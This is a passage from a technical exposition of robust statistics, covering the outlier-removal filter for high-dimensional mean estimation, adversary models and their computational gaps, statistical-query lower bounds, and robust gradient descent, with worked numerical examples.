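But computing the Tukey median is NP-hard in general, so a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for a large class of problems that have none known. Diakonikolas and Kane describe an alternative with the same order of error, which combines one-dimensional medians taken along a finite set of directions. The number of directions is exponential in d, however, and 2⁴⁰⁰ has 121 digits. Heuristics for the Tukey median run faster but lose accuracy as the dimension grows. Huber complained about this gap in 1997, asking for methods that would work "not merely on small,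 but also on medium sized regression problems", by which he meant a matrix of about 2,000 by 50.

### Outliers that move the mean inflate the variance

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, found a way to detect harmful outliers without checking each direction separately. Suppose the outliers shift the mean by Δ in some direction v. They make up only a share ε of the data, so on average they must lie Δ/ε from the clean mean along v. The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so they add at least

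ε × (Δ/ε)² = Δ²/ε

to the average squared deviation along v. In the 400-dimensional attack, Δ is 2 and this amounts to 40, whereas clean data would have a variance of 1.

Searching over directions is much easier for variance than for depth. The data's covariance matrix Σ gives the variance along any unit vector v as vᵀΣv. The largest variance over all directions is the top eigenvalue of Σ, and the direction that attains it is the top eigenvector. A computer can approximate both by repeatedly multiplying a vector by Σ, which is fast and avoids checking infinitely many directions one by one.

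This does not contradict the hardness of computing the Tukey median for arbitrary datasets, because the variance test relies on the inliers coming from a distribution whose variance has a known limit. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues remark that, for such data, an accurate estimate of the mean also approximates the Tukey median well, since both lie close to the true mean.

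### The certificate

A proof has to rule out the possibility that the inliers themselves misbehave. Diakonikolas and Kane use a condition called stability, stated here for clean data with variance 1. A set of inliers is (ε, δ)-stable, for some δ of at least ε, if the following holds for every direction after anyone deletes any share of up to ε of its points:

- the mean of the remaining points is within δ of the true mean μ, and
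- their average squared deviation from μ is within δ²/ε of 1.

The condition allows for deletions because both a strong adversary and the filter remove inliers. How small δ can be depends on the tails of the clean distribution. If we know only that the variance is at most 1 in every direction, δ is of order √ε. Then δ²/ε is a constant, and the second requirement is essentially an upper limit on the variance.

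A sample from a heavy-tailed distribution may fail the condition because of a few extreme inliers. In a 2020 paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues show that, except with exponentially small probability, most of the sample still satisfies it. One can then count the few remaining inliers as outliers in the proof, which does little harm to the result.

The certificate is a statement about the contaminated dataset that anyone can check without knowing which points are bad. If the inliers are stable and the top eigenvalue of the covariance of the whole dataset is at most 1 + λ, then the mean of the whole dataset is within a constant multiple of

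δ + √(ελ)

of the true mean.

To prove this, split the dataset into inliers and outliers, and let D be the distance between the means of the two groups. Along the line that joins the two means, the variance of the whole dataset is

(1 − ε) × (variance of the inliers) + ε × (variance of the outliers) + ε(1 − ε)D².

By stability, the variance of the inliers is at least about 1 − δ²/ε, and the variance of the outliers cannot be negative. If the total variance is at most 1 + λ, then εD² is at most a constant multiple of λ + δ²/ε, so εD is at most a constant multiple of √(ελ) + δ. The overall mean is at distance εD from the inlier mean, which is within δ of μ, so the overall mean is within a constant multiple of √(ελ) + δ of μ.

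If we know only an upper bound on the clean variance, a cruder version of the argument is enough. If the top eigenvalue is at most Λ, dropping the first two terms of the variance shows that the outliers have moved the mean by at most √(εΛ/(1 − ε)). When Λ is a constant, the error is of order √ε in any dimension.

### The filter, step by step

If the certificate holds, the algorithm returns the mean. Otherwise, it uses the direction of excess variance to decide which points to delete. The version below, from the 2017 paper, assumes only that the variance of the clean data is at most σ² in every direction. The data have been divided by σ, so the limit is 1.

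1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the current points.
2. Find the top eigenvalue and the top eigenvector v.
3. If the eigenvalue is at most 9, return the mean and stop.
4. Otherwise, give each point x a score equal to its squared distance from the current mean along v.
5. Draw a cutoff uniformly at random between 0 and the largest score, delete every point whose score is at or above it, and return to step 1.

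Each round deletes at least the point with the largest score, so the procedure has to end.

The algorithm chooses its cutoff at random because a bound on the variance only loosely constrains where the inliers lie. A fixed cutoff might remove a cluster of genuine but unusual points and miss most of the outliers, which could lie just below it. With Gaussian data the algorithm can be deterministic, because the Gaussian tail determines roughly how many inliers should lie beyond any given distance. If far more points than that lie beyond it, most of them must be outliers.

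### Why it removes more outliers than inliers

Step 5 deletes each point with probability equal to its score divided by the largest score. The expected number of deletions in any group of points is therefore proportional to the group's total score, so the filter deletes more outliers than good points on average if the outliers account for most of the total score.

The average score over all points is the variance along v, which is the top eigenvalue λ* and exceeds 9 whenever the filter deletes anything. The average score of the inliers is their variance along v plus the squared distance between their mean and the overall mean. This variance is at most about 2, allowing for sampling fluctuations, and the squared distance is at most a constant multiple of ελ*, by the reasoning behind the certificate. If ε is small enough, the inliers therefore account for at most a quarter of the total score,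 so the filter deletes at least three outliers for every inlier on average. Since there are only εn outliers, the expected number of inliers lost over all rounds is at most about εn/3.

An unlucky series of cutoffs could still delete too many inliers for this reasoning to apply. To control that risk, Diakonikolas and colleagues track the number of outliers left plus twice the number of inliers deleted. On average, this quantity never increases from one round to the next, so the deleted inliers make up more than a share 9ε of the data with probability at most 1/6.

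The constants in this proof are very loose. At ε = 0.1, a share of 9ε would be 90 percent of the data. One step also requires 6√ε ≤ 1/2, which holds only when ε is below about 0.7 percent. The proof shows how the error scales with ε and that it does not depend on d, but it guarantees nothing at the contamination rates the paper uses in its experiments.

### A worked example

In the earlier attack in 400 dimensions, there are 360,000 inliers, and the 40,000 outliers are all at (1, 1, …, 1). This point is one standard deviation from the mean in every coordinate but 20 standard deviations away along the diagonal.

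The overall mean lies 2 units along the diagonal. The variance in that direction is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 20² = 36.9,

while in every perpendicular direction it is close to 0.9. The top eigenvector therefore points almost exactly along the diagonal, and the eigenvalue is far above 9.

Each outlier has a score of (20 − 2)² = 324. An inlier at position z along the diagonal has a score of (z − 2)², which averages 1 + 4 = 5. The largest score among all 360,000 inliers is around 45. The outliers are a tenth of the points but account for 88 percent of the total score.

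The cutoff falls between 0 and 324. The filter always deletes all the outliers, because they share the largest score. In about six out of seven runs, the cutoff is above 45 and the filter deletes no inliers. Across all runs, it deletes an average of 1.5 percent of the inliers. In about 3 percent of runs, the cutoff is below 10 and the filter deletes at least 12 percent of the inliers, almost all from the side opposite the outliers. This shifts the mean of the remaining inliers by at least 0.23.

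In the second round, the top eigenvalue is usually about 1.07, and the excess over 1 is sampling noise. The filter then stops and returns a mean with an error of about 0.03, down from 2.0, which is the error the clean data alone would have given.

A smarter adversary would place the outliers 9.4 units from the centre instead of 20. The variance along the diagonal would then be about 8.9, just below the stopping level, so the filter would delete nothing and return a mean that is off by 0.94. For an eigenvalue of 9 at ε = 0.1, the crude version of the certificate bounds the shift at 1.0, so this attack is close to the worst that the filter can miss. A user who knows that the clean covariance is exactly the identity can set the stopping level much closer to 1, which lets the filter detect this attack and achieve sharper rates on Gaussian data.

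### Decoys

The mean may have moved in a different direction from the one with the largest variance. Lai and colleagues point out that an adversary can place a few outliers far out on opposite sides of the mean, where they inflate the variance without shifting the mean, and use the other outliers to shift the mean in a perpendicular direction.

Suppose that 1 percent of the points are split between +40 and −40 on one axis, and another 9 percent lie at distance 12 on a second axis. The variance is about 17 on the first axis and 13 on the second, but the whole shift in the mean, about 1.1, is on the second. A single round of filtering would remove the points at ±40 and leave the error in place. The filter checks the variance again after each round, so it then finds the second axis and removes the outliers there too. Lai and colleagues handle such cases with a recursive method that repeatedly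 halves the number of dimensions, and its error grows slightly with d, as √log d.

### Error, sample size and running time

If the clean data have variance at most σ² in every direction, the filter's error is at most a constant multiple of σ√ε. Only the constant can be improved, because even in one dimension no estimator can guarantee an error of smaller order. The bound holds under strong contamination, and therefore under Huber contamination too.

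The number of samples required is of order (d/ε) log d. With fewer, sampling error dominates. The 2020 paper gives the filter's error with n points as

O(σ√ε + σ√(d log d/n)),

and the best possible rate is the same without the log d. The 2017 analysis showed only that the filter succeeds with a fixed probability such as 2/3 or 9/10. The later one shows that a user can demand a much smaller failure probability τ at the cost of adding only a term of order σ√(log(1/τ)/n).

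For d = 400 and ε = 0.1, d/ε is 4,000 examples, which is easy to handle. For a model with a million parameters, it is 10 million examples, and storing one gradient for each would take 10 trillion numbers. The filter therefore cannot be used directly on the full gradients of large models.

Fewer samples are needed if the gradients vary mainly in a few directions. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the sample size then depends on the total variance divided by the variance in the top direction, the one with the greatest variance, rather than on d. If a million-parameter model has gradients whose total variance is 100 times that in the top direction, this effective dimension is 100, and the sample size needed falls to the order of 1,000, ignoring logarithms. Whether a given model's gradients have this property has to be tested empirically.

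The running time is polynomial in d and 1/ε. One multiplication by the covariance matrix takes on the order of nd operations, because the computer can work from the data points without forming the matrix. The number of rounds is harder to control, because an adversary can spread the outliers over many perpendicular directions and the filter examines only one per round. Diakonikolas and Kane report that on real datasets with planted outliers the randomised filter usually needs a small constant number of rounds. A deterministic variant, which lowers the weight of suspicious points instead of deleting them, may need as many as εn rounds.

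Later algorithms limit the total time even in the worst case. Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge, and separately Dong, Hopkins and Li, published methods in 2019 that run in time nearly proportional to nd, the size of the dataset, when ε is a fixed constant. Dong and colleagues do this by scoring points along many directions at once. The original 2016 paper also contained a slower alternative to the filter. This alternative assigns weights to the points by convex programming and relies on the ellipsoid method, which runs in polynomial time but is seldom practical.

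### How it performs

Diakonikolas and colleagues report that their first implementation, a direct translation of the 2016 algorithm, often removed no outliers because its thresholds were too conservative. They then measured distances along v from the median instead of the mean, which the outliers had already shifted, and adjusted the cutoff until each filtering step removed a fraction of the data between 0.5ε and 1.5ε.

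They then tested the filter on synthetic Gaussian data with identity covariance, ε = 0.1 and dimension d between 100 and 400. They used 10d/ε² points, which is 400,000 at d = 400, and drew the outliers from a mixture of two distributions with independent binary coordinates. The errors of the plain mean, the geometric median, the mean after deleting points with large norm, and a method based on random subsamples all grew with the dimension. The filter's error was almost identical to that of the mean of the inliers alone.

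This result reflects the particular outliers tested more than the worst case. For any method at ε = 0.1, some choice of outliers causes an error of at least 0.14, however much data is available, so an excess error close to zero means these outliers were not the most damaging. The paper reports the same pattern for several outlier distributions, but none of those it describes was optimised against the filter.

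The filter can remove genuine data along with outliers. Earlier researchers had found that the two main directions of variation in the genes of 1,387 Europeans roughly reproduce a map of Europe. Diakonikolas and colleagues added outliers to a 20-dimensional version of this dataset, which ruined the map, and then largely recovered it with a version of the filter designed for covariances. However, the filter also removed some of the real people, particularly from Turkey, which had only four people in the dataset, and from Eastern Europe. By the filter's criteria, a small group that differs from the majority in a consistent direction looks much like a coordinated attack. In training data, such a group may be the examples that a model most needs to learn from.

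### What the filter must know

The version with the stopping level of 9 does not use ε, but it needs σ because the data must first be divided by σ. If the user sets σ ten times too high, the effective stopping level becomes 900, and the filter would stop without deleting a point in the worked example. If σ is too low, even clean data fail the test, and the filter keeps deleting inliers.

This is awkward for gradients because σ changes during training. In the model that predicts y as wx, with noise of variance 1, the gradient's variance falls from 201 when w is 10 units from the true parameter to 1 at the true parameter. A σ that suits the end of training would make the filter throw away most of the good data at the beginning.

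Other versions of the filter need ε instead. The 2020 paper shows that essentially the same algorithm works when σ is unknown, if ε is given. The 2016 algorithms assume that ε is known, but Diakonikolas and colleagues describe how to drop this assumption for families such as Gaussians with a known covariance. The user runs the algorithm with a series of guesses for ε, each larger than the last by a fixed factor, then compares the resulting distributions in pairs on held-out data and discards any that fits clearly worse than another.

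If the variance bound is the only assumption about the clean data, a method needs to know at least one of ε and σ to guarantee an error of order σ√ε. In the earlier dataset, 90 percent of the gradients are at 0 and 10 percent are at M. If there is no contamination, ε is zero and the true mean is 0.1M. If every gradient at M is an outlier, σ is zero and the true mean is 0. The error would have to be zero in both cases, but no single estimate can equal both 0.1M and 0.

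## Gaussian data: what an adaptive adversary costs

Gaussian data allow a much smaller error than the √ε that the filter guarantees under a variance bound. For n points from a Gaussian in d dimensions with unknown mean and identity covariance, the best possible error is the one that Chen, Gao and Ren found, of order

√(d/n) + ε,

The second term is also of order ε under strong contamination, so the choice of adversary doesn't change its order. But the methods known to achieve this rate under strong contamination take time that grows faster than any polynomial in d and 1/ε, while the known polynomial-time methods only reduce the second term to about ε√log(1/ε).

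At ε = 0.01, leaving constants aside, √ε is 0.1, ε√log(1/ε) is 0.021 and ε is 0.01. Most of the gain, from 0.1 to 0.021, comes from knowing that the data are Gaussian, and the fast algorithms then miss the optimum by a factor of 2.1. This factor rises only to 3.7 at a contamination rate of one in a million. Detecting the gap also takes a lot of data. In 400 dimensions, the sampling error √(d/n) falls to 0.01 only at n = 4,000,000, and with 40,000 points it is 0.1, much larger than the gap. The gap is minor in practice, but it is of theoretical interest because it disappears when the adversary can only add points.

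### Swapping one tail for the other

An adversary who can delete points can shift the mean without changing the variance, which the filter monitors. With unlimited data and ε = 0.01, the adversary picks a direction v and removes the lowest 1 percent of the points along it, all of them more than 2.3 standard deviations below the mean. The adversary then puts the replacements 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. Both changes push the mean the same way, by 0.054 in total. The deletions lower the variance, and the additions raise it back to 1.00.

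A Huber adversary cannot do this. To move the mean by 0.054 with 1 percent of the data, it must place the outliers 5.4 standard deviations out on average, which raises the variance along v to at least 1.28. If it keeps the variance at 1, it can place the outliers only about one standard deviation out, which moves the mean by 0.01.

Anyone who knew v could undo most of the damage by taking the median along it, which would be off by only 0.025. But the covariance matrix contains no information about v. The third moments do, because the data are lopsided along v, but in 400 dimensions there are 64 million of them to estimate. A more careful adversary can disguise the third moments too, and then the fourth, which forces the defender to search ever larger tables of higher moments.

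### Statistical queries

Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, turned this idea into a lower bound on computing time. A statistical query is a request for the average of a function f over the distribution that generates the data. The algorithm may choose any f with values between −1 and 1, and the reply may be any number within a tolerance τ of the true average. A statistical query (SQ) algorithm learns about the data only through such replies. Answering one query from real data takes on the order of 1/τ² examples.

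The restriction is fairly mild, because means, covariances and average gradients are all averages of functions of a single example, and the filter can also run on statistical queries.

Their hard case is a family of distributions that look like a standard Gaussian in every direction except a hidden one, v. Along v, they shift the Gaussian's mean by ε and add a small polynomial correction to the central part of its density, so that the first m moments match those of a standard Gaussian. The correction is small enough to fit within the adversary's budget. An algorithm that estimates the mean accurately would reveal v, so they still have to show that v is hard to find.

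A test along the wrong direction detects almost no difference from a standard Gaussian. If u is another unit vector, the chi-squared divergence (an average squared relative gap between two densities) between the data projected onto u and a standard Gaussian is at most (u·v)^(2(m+1)) times the divergence along v. In 10,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have an inner product of magnitude about 0.01, so with three matched moments the factor is about 10⁻¹⁶. Exponentially many directions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so an algorithm must either try an enormous number of them or make queries with a tiny tolerance.

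For an error of order ε, the bound comes to

d^(Ω(log^(1/4)(1/ε))),

where Ω hides a constant. The exponent grows without limit as ε shrinks, so no SQ algorithm reaches this error in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. The same holds for any target that improves on ε√log(1/ε) by a fixed power of the logarithm. The paper also gives an SQ algorithm that does achieve error of order ε, by filtering on higher moments, in time d^(O(√log(1/ε))).

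This result is unconditional for SQ algorithms, which is rare for a lower bound on computing time. It does not limit the sample size, since SQ algorithms with nearly optimal sample sizes exist, although they take exponential time. It also does not exclude a fast algorithm of another kind. For example, Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, learns parity functions from noiseless examples in polynomial time, although every SQ algorithm for that task needs exponential time. Diakonikolas and colleagues add in their 2023 paper on Huber contamination that methods based on low-degree polynomials of the data, another broad class, appear to face the same barrier for Gaussian means.

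The bound is also not very informative at any particular contamination rate. At ε = 0.01, log^(1/4)(1/ε) is about 1.5 and √log(1/ε) is about 2.1, and each is multiplied by an unspecified constant.

### An algorithm for added outliers

The proof requires an adversary who both adds and removes probability, so it does not apply to Huber contamination, where a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve error of order ε. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) gave the first such algorithm, with an error within a factor of √2 of the optimum. The 2023 paper made the approach nearly as fast as reading the data.

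Both exploit the fact that under Huber contamination only the algorithm deletes inliers. A strong adversary can delete the top 1 percent of a Gaussian along some direction before the algorithm starts, which moves the mean by 0.027. A Huber adversary cannot do this, and the algorithm can tolerate losing a share ε/log(1/ε) of the inliers, which is about 0.2 percent at ε = 0.01. Even if all of these came from one tail, the mean would move by only 0.007.

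The algorithm must then remove outliers while staying within this small allowance. The ordinary filter can't do this because it checks one direction at a time. To keep all but 0.2 percent of the inliers, its cutoff must be at a squared distance of about 9.5, so it misses outliers closer than that. In general, these outliers can keep the variance at about 1 + ε log(1/ε). The certificate bounds the error by a multiple of ε + √(ελ) when the top eigenvalue is 1 + λ. With λ at about ε log(1/ε), this bound is no better than a multiple of ε√log(1/ε).

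A filter can use a tighter cutoff per direction when it projects the data onto many perpendicular directions at once. The squared length of an inlier's projection onto k directions is a sum of k terms that average 1, and such sums stay close to k. With 20 directions, a cutoff that removes 0.2 percent of the inliers is about 43, or 2.2 per direction. With 100 directions, it is about 1.5 per direction. Outliers that survive the filter can still be extreme along one or two directions, but not along all k. The filter can therefore bring the k-th largest eigenvalue down to 1 + O(ε), though not the largest.

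The plain mean is now accurate to order ε in all but at most k directions. Within the subspace spanned by those k directions, the 2017 algorithm uses medians along a large set of directions. This takes time exponential in k, but k is only of order log(1/ε), so the total time is polynomial in 1/ε.

The 2017 method always filters along the top k eigenvectors, and an adversary can arrange the outliers so that each round leaves those in other directions untouched. This makes its running time of order nd². The 2023 algorithm chooses directions at random instead:

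1. Run an existing fast filter to remove the worst outliers.
2. Multiply random vectors repeatedly by the excess covariance (roughly the covariance minus the identity), which tilts them towards directions of large variance.
3. If two such vectors are usually almost perpendicular, the excess variance is spread over many directions. Draw a batch of them and apply the multi-directional filter.
4. If they often point the same way, a few directions dominate. Set one of these aside and project the data onto the space perpendicular to it.
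5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no remaining direction has variance above 1 + O(ε), then take the mean of the remaining data in those directions.
6. Estimate the mean along the directions set aside with the slower 2017 algorithm, using fresh data.

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that each pass through step 3 or 4 shrinks a measure of the total excess variance by a definite fraction. The number of passes, and so the number of directions set aside, is therefore at most a power of log(d/ε). This means the slow algorithm in step 6 works in very few dimensions.

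The algorithm needs about d/ε² points and runs in time about nd + 1/ε^(2+c), ignoring logarithmic factors, with an error of order ε/c. The user picks the constant c between 0 and 1, and a smaller c makes the algorithm faster but less accurate. The algorithm takes ε as an input, and the guarantee holds only when ε is below some small, unspecified constant. The guarantee also covers some symmetric distributions with tails similar to a Gaussian's, but not sub-Gaussian data in general.

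### Adding, replacing and seeing

Blanc and Valiant proved that polynomially more data can offset the advantage an adversary gains from seeing the sample, which seems at first to contradict the gap between ε and ε√log(1/ε). Their conversion also preserves polynomial running time, so one might expect it to turn the fast algorithm for Huber contamination into an equally accurate one for strong contamination.

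It does not, because their theorem does not convert an adversary who adds points into one who replaces them. The Huber algorithm, run on a random subset of a larger sample, keeps its error of order ε against an adversary who sees every clean point but can only add outliers. The lower bound of Diakonikolas and colleagues holds even when the adversary replaces points without seeing them. The computational gap therefore comes from the adversary's ability to delete clean points.

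| Adversary | Sees the clean sample? | Can remove inliers? | Best error with unlimited computing | Best known error in time polynomial in d and 1/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination | No | No | ε | ε |
| Adaptive additive contamination | Yes | No | ε | ε, with a polynomially larger sample |
| General non-adaptive contamination | No | Yes | ε | ε√log(1/ε) |
| Strong contamination | Yes | Yes | ε | ε√log(1/ε) |

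The entries omit constants. A fast algorithm outside the SQ class could still improve the last two rows. By the same theorem, an improvement for blind replacement would carry over to strong contamination.

An adversary who sees the sample mainly increases the amount of data the learner needs. Blanc and Valiant illustrate this with the task of estimating how many values a uniform distribution can take, when the adversary may only delete points. With a million possible values and a blind adversary, who can't see the sample, the task takes on the order of a thousand samples, ignoring logarithms, because a few thousand draws contain some repeats and the number of values can be estimated from how often they occur. An adversary who sees the sample can delete the repeats, and the task then takes on the order of a million samples. They also cite a later construction on an infinite domain, where finitely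 many samples are enough against blind additions, but no finite number is enough against additions made after seeing the data. That construction is no obstacle for Gaussian data, since a computer stores each coordinate to finite precision.

### Linear regression

The 2023 paper extends the result to linear regression with Gaussian inputs. Each clean example has an input x drawn from a Gaussian with identity covariance and a label y equal to β·x plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The aim is to recover β.

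Robust gradient estimation is the natural approach, but it does not achieve the sharp rate for Gaussian means, because Gaussian data do not produce Gaussian gradients. With half the squared error as the loss, the per-example gradient at zero parameters is −yx, and its mean is −β. A product of two Gaussian variables has heavier tails than a Gaussian and is not symmetric about its mean. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that methods based on averaging yx have errors of order σε log(1/ε) or more, about 0.046σ at ε = 0.01.

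Their algorithm avoids the product by conditioning on the label. Clean examples with the same label a have exactly Gaussian inputs, with mean aβ/(σ² + ‖β‖²) and nearly the identity covariance if β is small. The algorithm first gets a rough estimate from an existing algorithm and subtracts its predictions from the labels, which makes the remaining β small. It then picks a random a, keeps the examples whose labels lie in a narrow window around a, applies the robust mean estimator to their inputs, and rescales the result.

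The window has to be random because an adversary who knew its position could give every outlier a label inside it. At ε = 0.01, a window centred half a standard deviation from zero captures about 15 percent of the inliers, so this attack would raise the contamination rate among the selected examples from 1 percent to about 6 percent. With a random window, the average rate stays at about 2 percent or less, wherever the adversary puts the labels.

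The error is of order σε. The method needs about d/ε² examples and has nearly the same running time as mean estimation. No earlier polynomial-time method had reached this error under Huber contamination. The guarantee holds with probability at least 0.9.

### When the covariance is unknown

All of this relies on knowing the covariance of the clean data, because otherwise excess variance along some direction may be genuine. The 2017 algorithm for an unknown covariance still achieves error of order ε under Huber contamination, but its running time is quasi-polynomial in 1/ε, meaning the exponent grows with a power of log(1/ε). The 2023 paper lists a polynomial-time version as an open problem.

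Citing earlier work, including a paper on robust regression, Diakonikolas and colleagues report that polynomial-time SQ and low-degree algorithms also need more samples, about d², to estimate a Gaussian mean with error of smaller order than √ε when the covariance is unknown. Without a limit on computing time, a number proportional to d is enough for error of order ε at any fixed ε. For a model with a million parameters, the requirement rises from a multiple of a million examples to a multiple of a trillion.

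Huber's adversary, which can only add points, can cause such gaps as well. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that an SQ algorithm needs either nearly d² samples or exponential time to estimate an unknown Gaussian covariance to within a factor of two in every direction. They find a similar gap for a mean with only k nonzero coordinates. About k log d samples contain enough information to estimate this mean to a fixed accuracy, but an SQ algorithm needs nearly k² samples unless it takes time exponential in k.

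## Gradient descent with a robust gradient at every step

Training needs a new robust mean estimate at every step, because the gradients change whenever the parameters do. In *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018) ran gradient descent with a robust estimate in place of the average gradient at each step. Under contamination, every such estimate has an error that more data cannot remove. Prasad and colleagues prove that these errors don't accumulate over many steps if the risk curves upwards in every direction and ε is small enough.

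Most earlier robust methods changed the loss, as Huber did. Prasad and colleagues note that the versions with the strongest guarantees require minimising nonconvex functions, which is computationally intractable. They leave the loss alone and change only the step. The procedure takes a starting point θ⁰, a step size η and a number of steps T:

1. Split the n examples into T batches of equal size.
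2. At step t, compute the gradient of every example in batch t at the current parameters θᵗ.
3. Pass these gradients to a robust mean estimator, which returns a vector g(θᵗ).
4. Move to θᵗ − ηg(θᵗ). If the parameters have to stay in some convex set, move to the nearest point of that set.
5. Go on to the next batch, and stop after T steps.

The University of Washington's *Lecture 17* (2025) presents step 3 as almost a black box that works with any robust mean estimator, including the filter.

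### Halving the space

Prasad and colleagues took their estimator from Lai and colleagues, with small changes. It works on d-dimensional vectors as follows:

1. **Truncate.** Find a rough centre one coordinate at a time. Keep the points in the smallest ball around it that contains a share of about (1 − ε)² of the data, and drop the others.
2. **Split.** Compute the covariance matrix of the remaining points. Let V be the space spanned by the d/2 directions of largest variance (the top principal components), and W the space spanned by the other d/2.
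3. **Average.** In W, take the plain mean.
4. **Recurse.** Project the points onto V and return to step 1 with half as many dimensions.
5. **Finish.** When one dimension is left, find the shortest interval that contains a share of about (1 − ε)² of the points, and average the points inside it.

The plain mean is accurate in W because outliers cannot inflate the variance much in most directions at once. Suppose the clean data are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. After truncation, every point is within a constant multiple of √d of the centre, so the outliers add at most a constant multiple of εd to the variance, summed over all directions. They therefore cannot add much more than ε in each of d/2 directions, and the excess variance in W is of order ε in every direction. By the argument behind the filter's certificate, an excess variance of λ lets the mean shift by at most about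 √(ελ), which here is of order ε.

The mean may have shifted much further in V, but halving the dimension makes outliers easier to detect. In the earlier attack in 400 dimensions, all outliers sit at (1, 1, …, 1), at distance 20 from the true mean. Nearly all inliers are also about 20 from the mean, so the first truncation leaves the outliers in. The outliers' direction has by far the largest variance, so it ends up in V. After the projection onto 200 dimensions, the inliers lie about 14 from the mean while the outliers are still at 20, so the second truncation removes the outliers.

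Each level of the recursion leaves some error in its own space W, and these spaces are perpendicular, so the squared errors add. Halving the dimension from d to one takes log₂ d levels, and if each leaves an error of at most e, the total is at most about e√(log₂ d). With a million dimensions there are about 20 levels and the factor is about 4.5, compared with 1,000 for a method whose error grows as √d. The filter avoids this factor because it runs until no direction has too much variance.

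How the error depends on ε is a separate matter. If the clean data vary more in some directions than in others, the algorithm can't tell whether extra variance in W is genuine or comes from a shift in the mean. Lai and colleagues prove an error of order ε√(log d) for Gaussian data with equal variance in every direction. With equal variances and only four bounded moments, it is ε^(3/4)√(log d). With unequal variances, the general bound is √(ε log d). Gradients usually have unequal variances, so Prasad and colleagues use the last of these. With enough data, and if the clean gradients have bounded fourth moments,

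‖g(θ) − ∇R(θ)‖ ≤ C√(ε log d) × √v(θ),

where v(θ) is the largest variance of the clean gradients at θ in any direction and C is an unspecified constant.

In their analysis, sampling error falls below √ε only when each batch has on the order of d²/ε examples. For 1,000 parameters and ε = 0.01, that is 100 million examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the filter's guarantee requires about 100,000. The computation is fast at moderate size. Lai and colleagues report that their code handled 5,000 points in 500 dimensions in under a couple of seconds on a laptop.

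### Why the errors do not pile up

In regression the clean gradients scatter more widely the farther θ is from the best parameters θ*. Prasad and colleagues therefore allow the error of the gradient estimate to grow with that distance:

‖g(θ) − ∇R(θ)‖ ≤ α‖θ − θ*‖ + β.

The analysis assumes that the curvature of the risk (its second derivative along any straight line) lies between two positive numbers τ_ℓ and τ_u. The step size is η = 2/(τ_ℓ + τ_u).

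Consider first a step with the exact gradient. Write Δ for θᵗ − θ*. After the step the squared distance from θ* is

‖Δ‖² − 2η∇R·Δ + η²‖∇R‖².

A standard inequality for functions with such curvature gives

∇R·Δ ≥ (τ_ℓτ_u‖Δ‖² + ‖∇R‖²)/(τ_ℓ + τ_u).

Substituting this makes the terms in ‖∇R‖² cancel, which is the reason for this choice of η. The squared distance is then at most ρ²‖Δ‖², where

ρ = (τ_u − τ_ℓ)/(τ_u + τ_ℓ).

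An exact step thus shrinks the distance by a factor of ρ or better. The robust step ends at most η(α‖Δ‖ + β) away from where the exact step would have ended, so by the triangle inequality

‖θᵗ⁺¹ − θ*‖ ≤ κ‖θᵗ − θ*‖ + ηβ, with κ = ρ + ηα.

Moving to the nearest point of a convex set that contains θ* cannot increase the distance to θ*. Applying the inequality t times gives

‖θᵗ − θ*‖ ≤ κᵗ‖θ⁰ − θ*‖ + ηβ(1 + κ + … + κᵗ⁻¹) ≤ κᵗ‖θ⁰ − θ*‖ + ηβ/(1 − κ).

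If κ is below 1, the first term vanishes and the second is the floor. The errors don't pile up because each step shrinks the effect of all earlier ones, so an error from ten steps ago counts only κ¹⁰ times as much as a new one. (Prasad and colleagues leave out the factor η when they state the theorem, but their proof yields it.)

With this step size, 1 − κ equals η(τ_ℓ − α), so κ is below 1 exactly when α is below τ_ℓ, and the floor simplifies to β/(τ_ℓ − α). At distance ‖Δ‖ from the solution, the true gradient has length at least τ_ℓ‖Δ‖. So if α < τ_ℓ, the error is smaller than the true gradient far from the solution.

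The proof fails for neural networks because their risk isn't convex. The University of Washington lecture therefore uses a weaker goal for the general problem, which is to find a point where the gradient of the risk is small. Descent with robust gradients can reach such a point. If the gradient error is at most β everywhere and the step size is 1/τ_u, each step lowers the risk by at least (‖∇R‖² − β²)/(2τ_u), so descent can stall only where the gradient's norm is at most β. But the risk may still be high there, and the same β has to bound the error at every θ the algorithm visits.

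### Linear regression from a bad start

Let the clean inputs x be Gaussian with identity covariance, and let the labels be y = x·θ* plus independent noise of standard deviation σ. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient of one example is x(x·Δ) minus x times the noise, where Δ = θ − θ*. Its mean is Δ, so the curvature is 1 in every direction, the step size is 1 and ρ is 0. One step with the exact gradient therefore reaches θ*.

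The variance of the gradients is 2‖Δ‖² + σ² along Δ and ‖Δ‖² + σ² in every perpendicular direction. Suppose a robust estimator has an error of exactly √ε times the largest standard deviation, with no other constant and no log d. Since the square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots,

√ε × √(2‖Δ‖² + σ²) ≤ √(2ε)‖Δ‖ + √ε σ,

so α = √(2ε) and β = √ε σ. At ε = 0.01, κ is about 0.14 and the floor is 0.1σ/(1 − 0.14), or about 0.12σ. The table follows the bound from a starting point at distance 10σ.

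| Steps taken | Distance from θ*, at most | Largest standard deviation of the clean gradients | Error of the next gradient estimate, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10σ | 14.2σ | 1.51σ |
| 1 | 1.51σ | 2.4σ | 0.31σ |
| 2 | 0.31σ | 1.1σ | 0.14σ |
| 3 | 0.14σ | 1.0σ | 0.12σ |
| 4 | 0.12σ | 1.0σ | 0.12σ |

At the start, the clean gradients are so scattered that a robust estimate can be off by 1.5σ. This error is still small compared with the true gradient, which has length 10σ, so the first step removes most of the distance to the optimum. The gradients at the new point are much less scattered, which makes outliers easier to detect and the next estimate more accurate. A bad starting point therefore adds a few steps but doesn't increase the final error.

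### How much contamination the method tolerates

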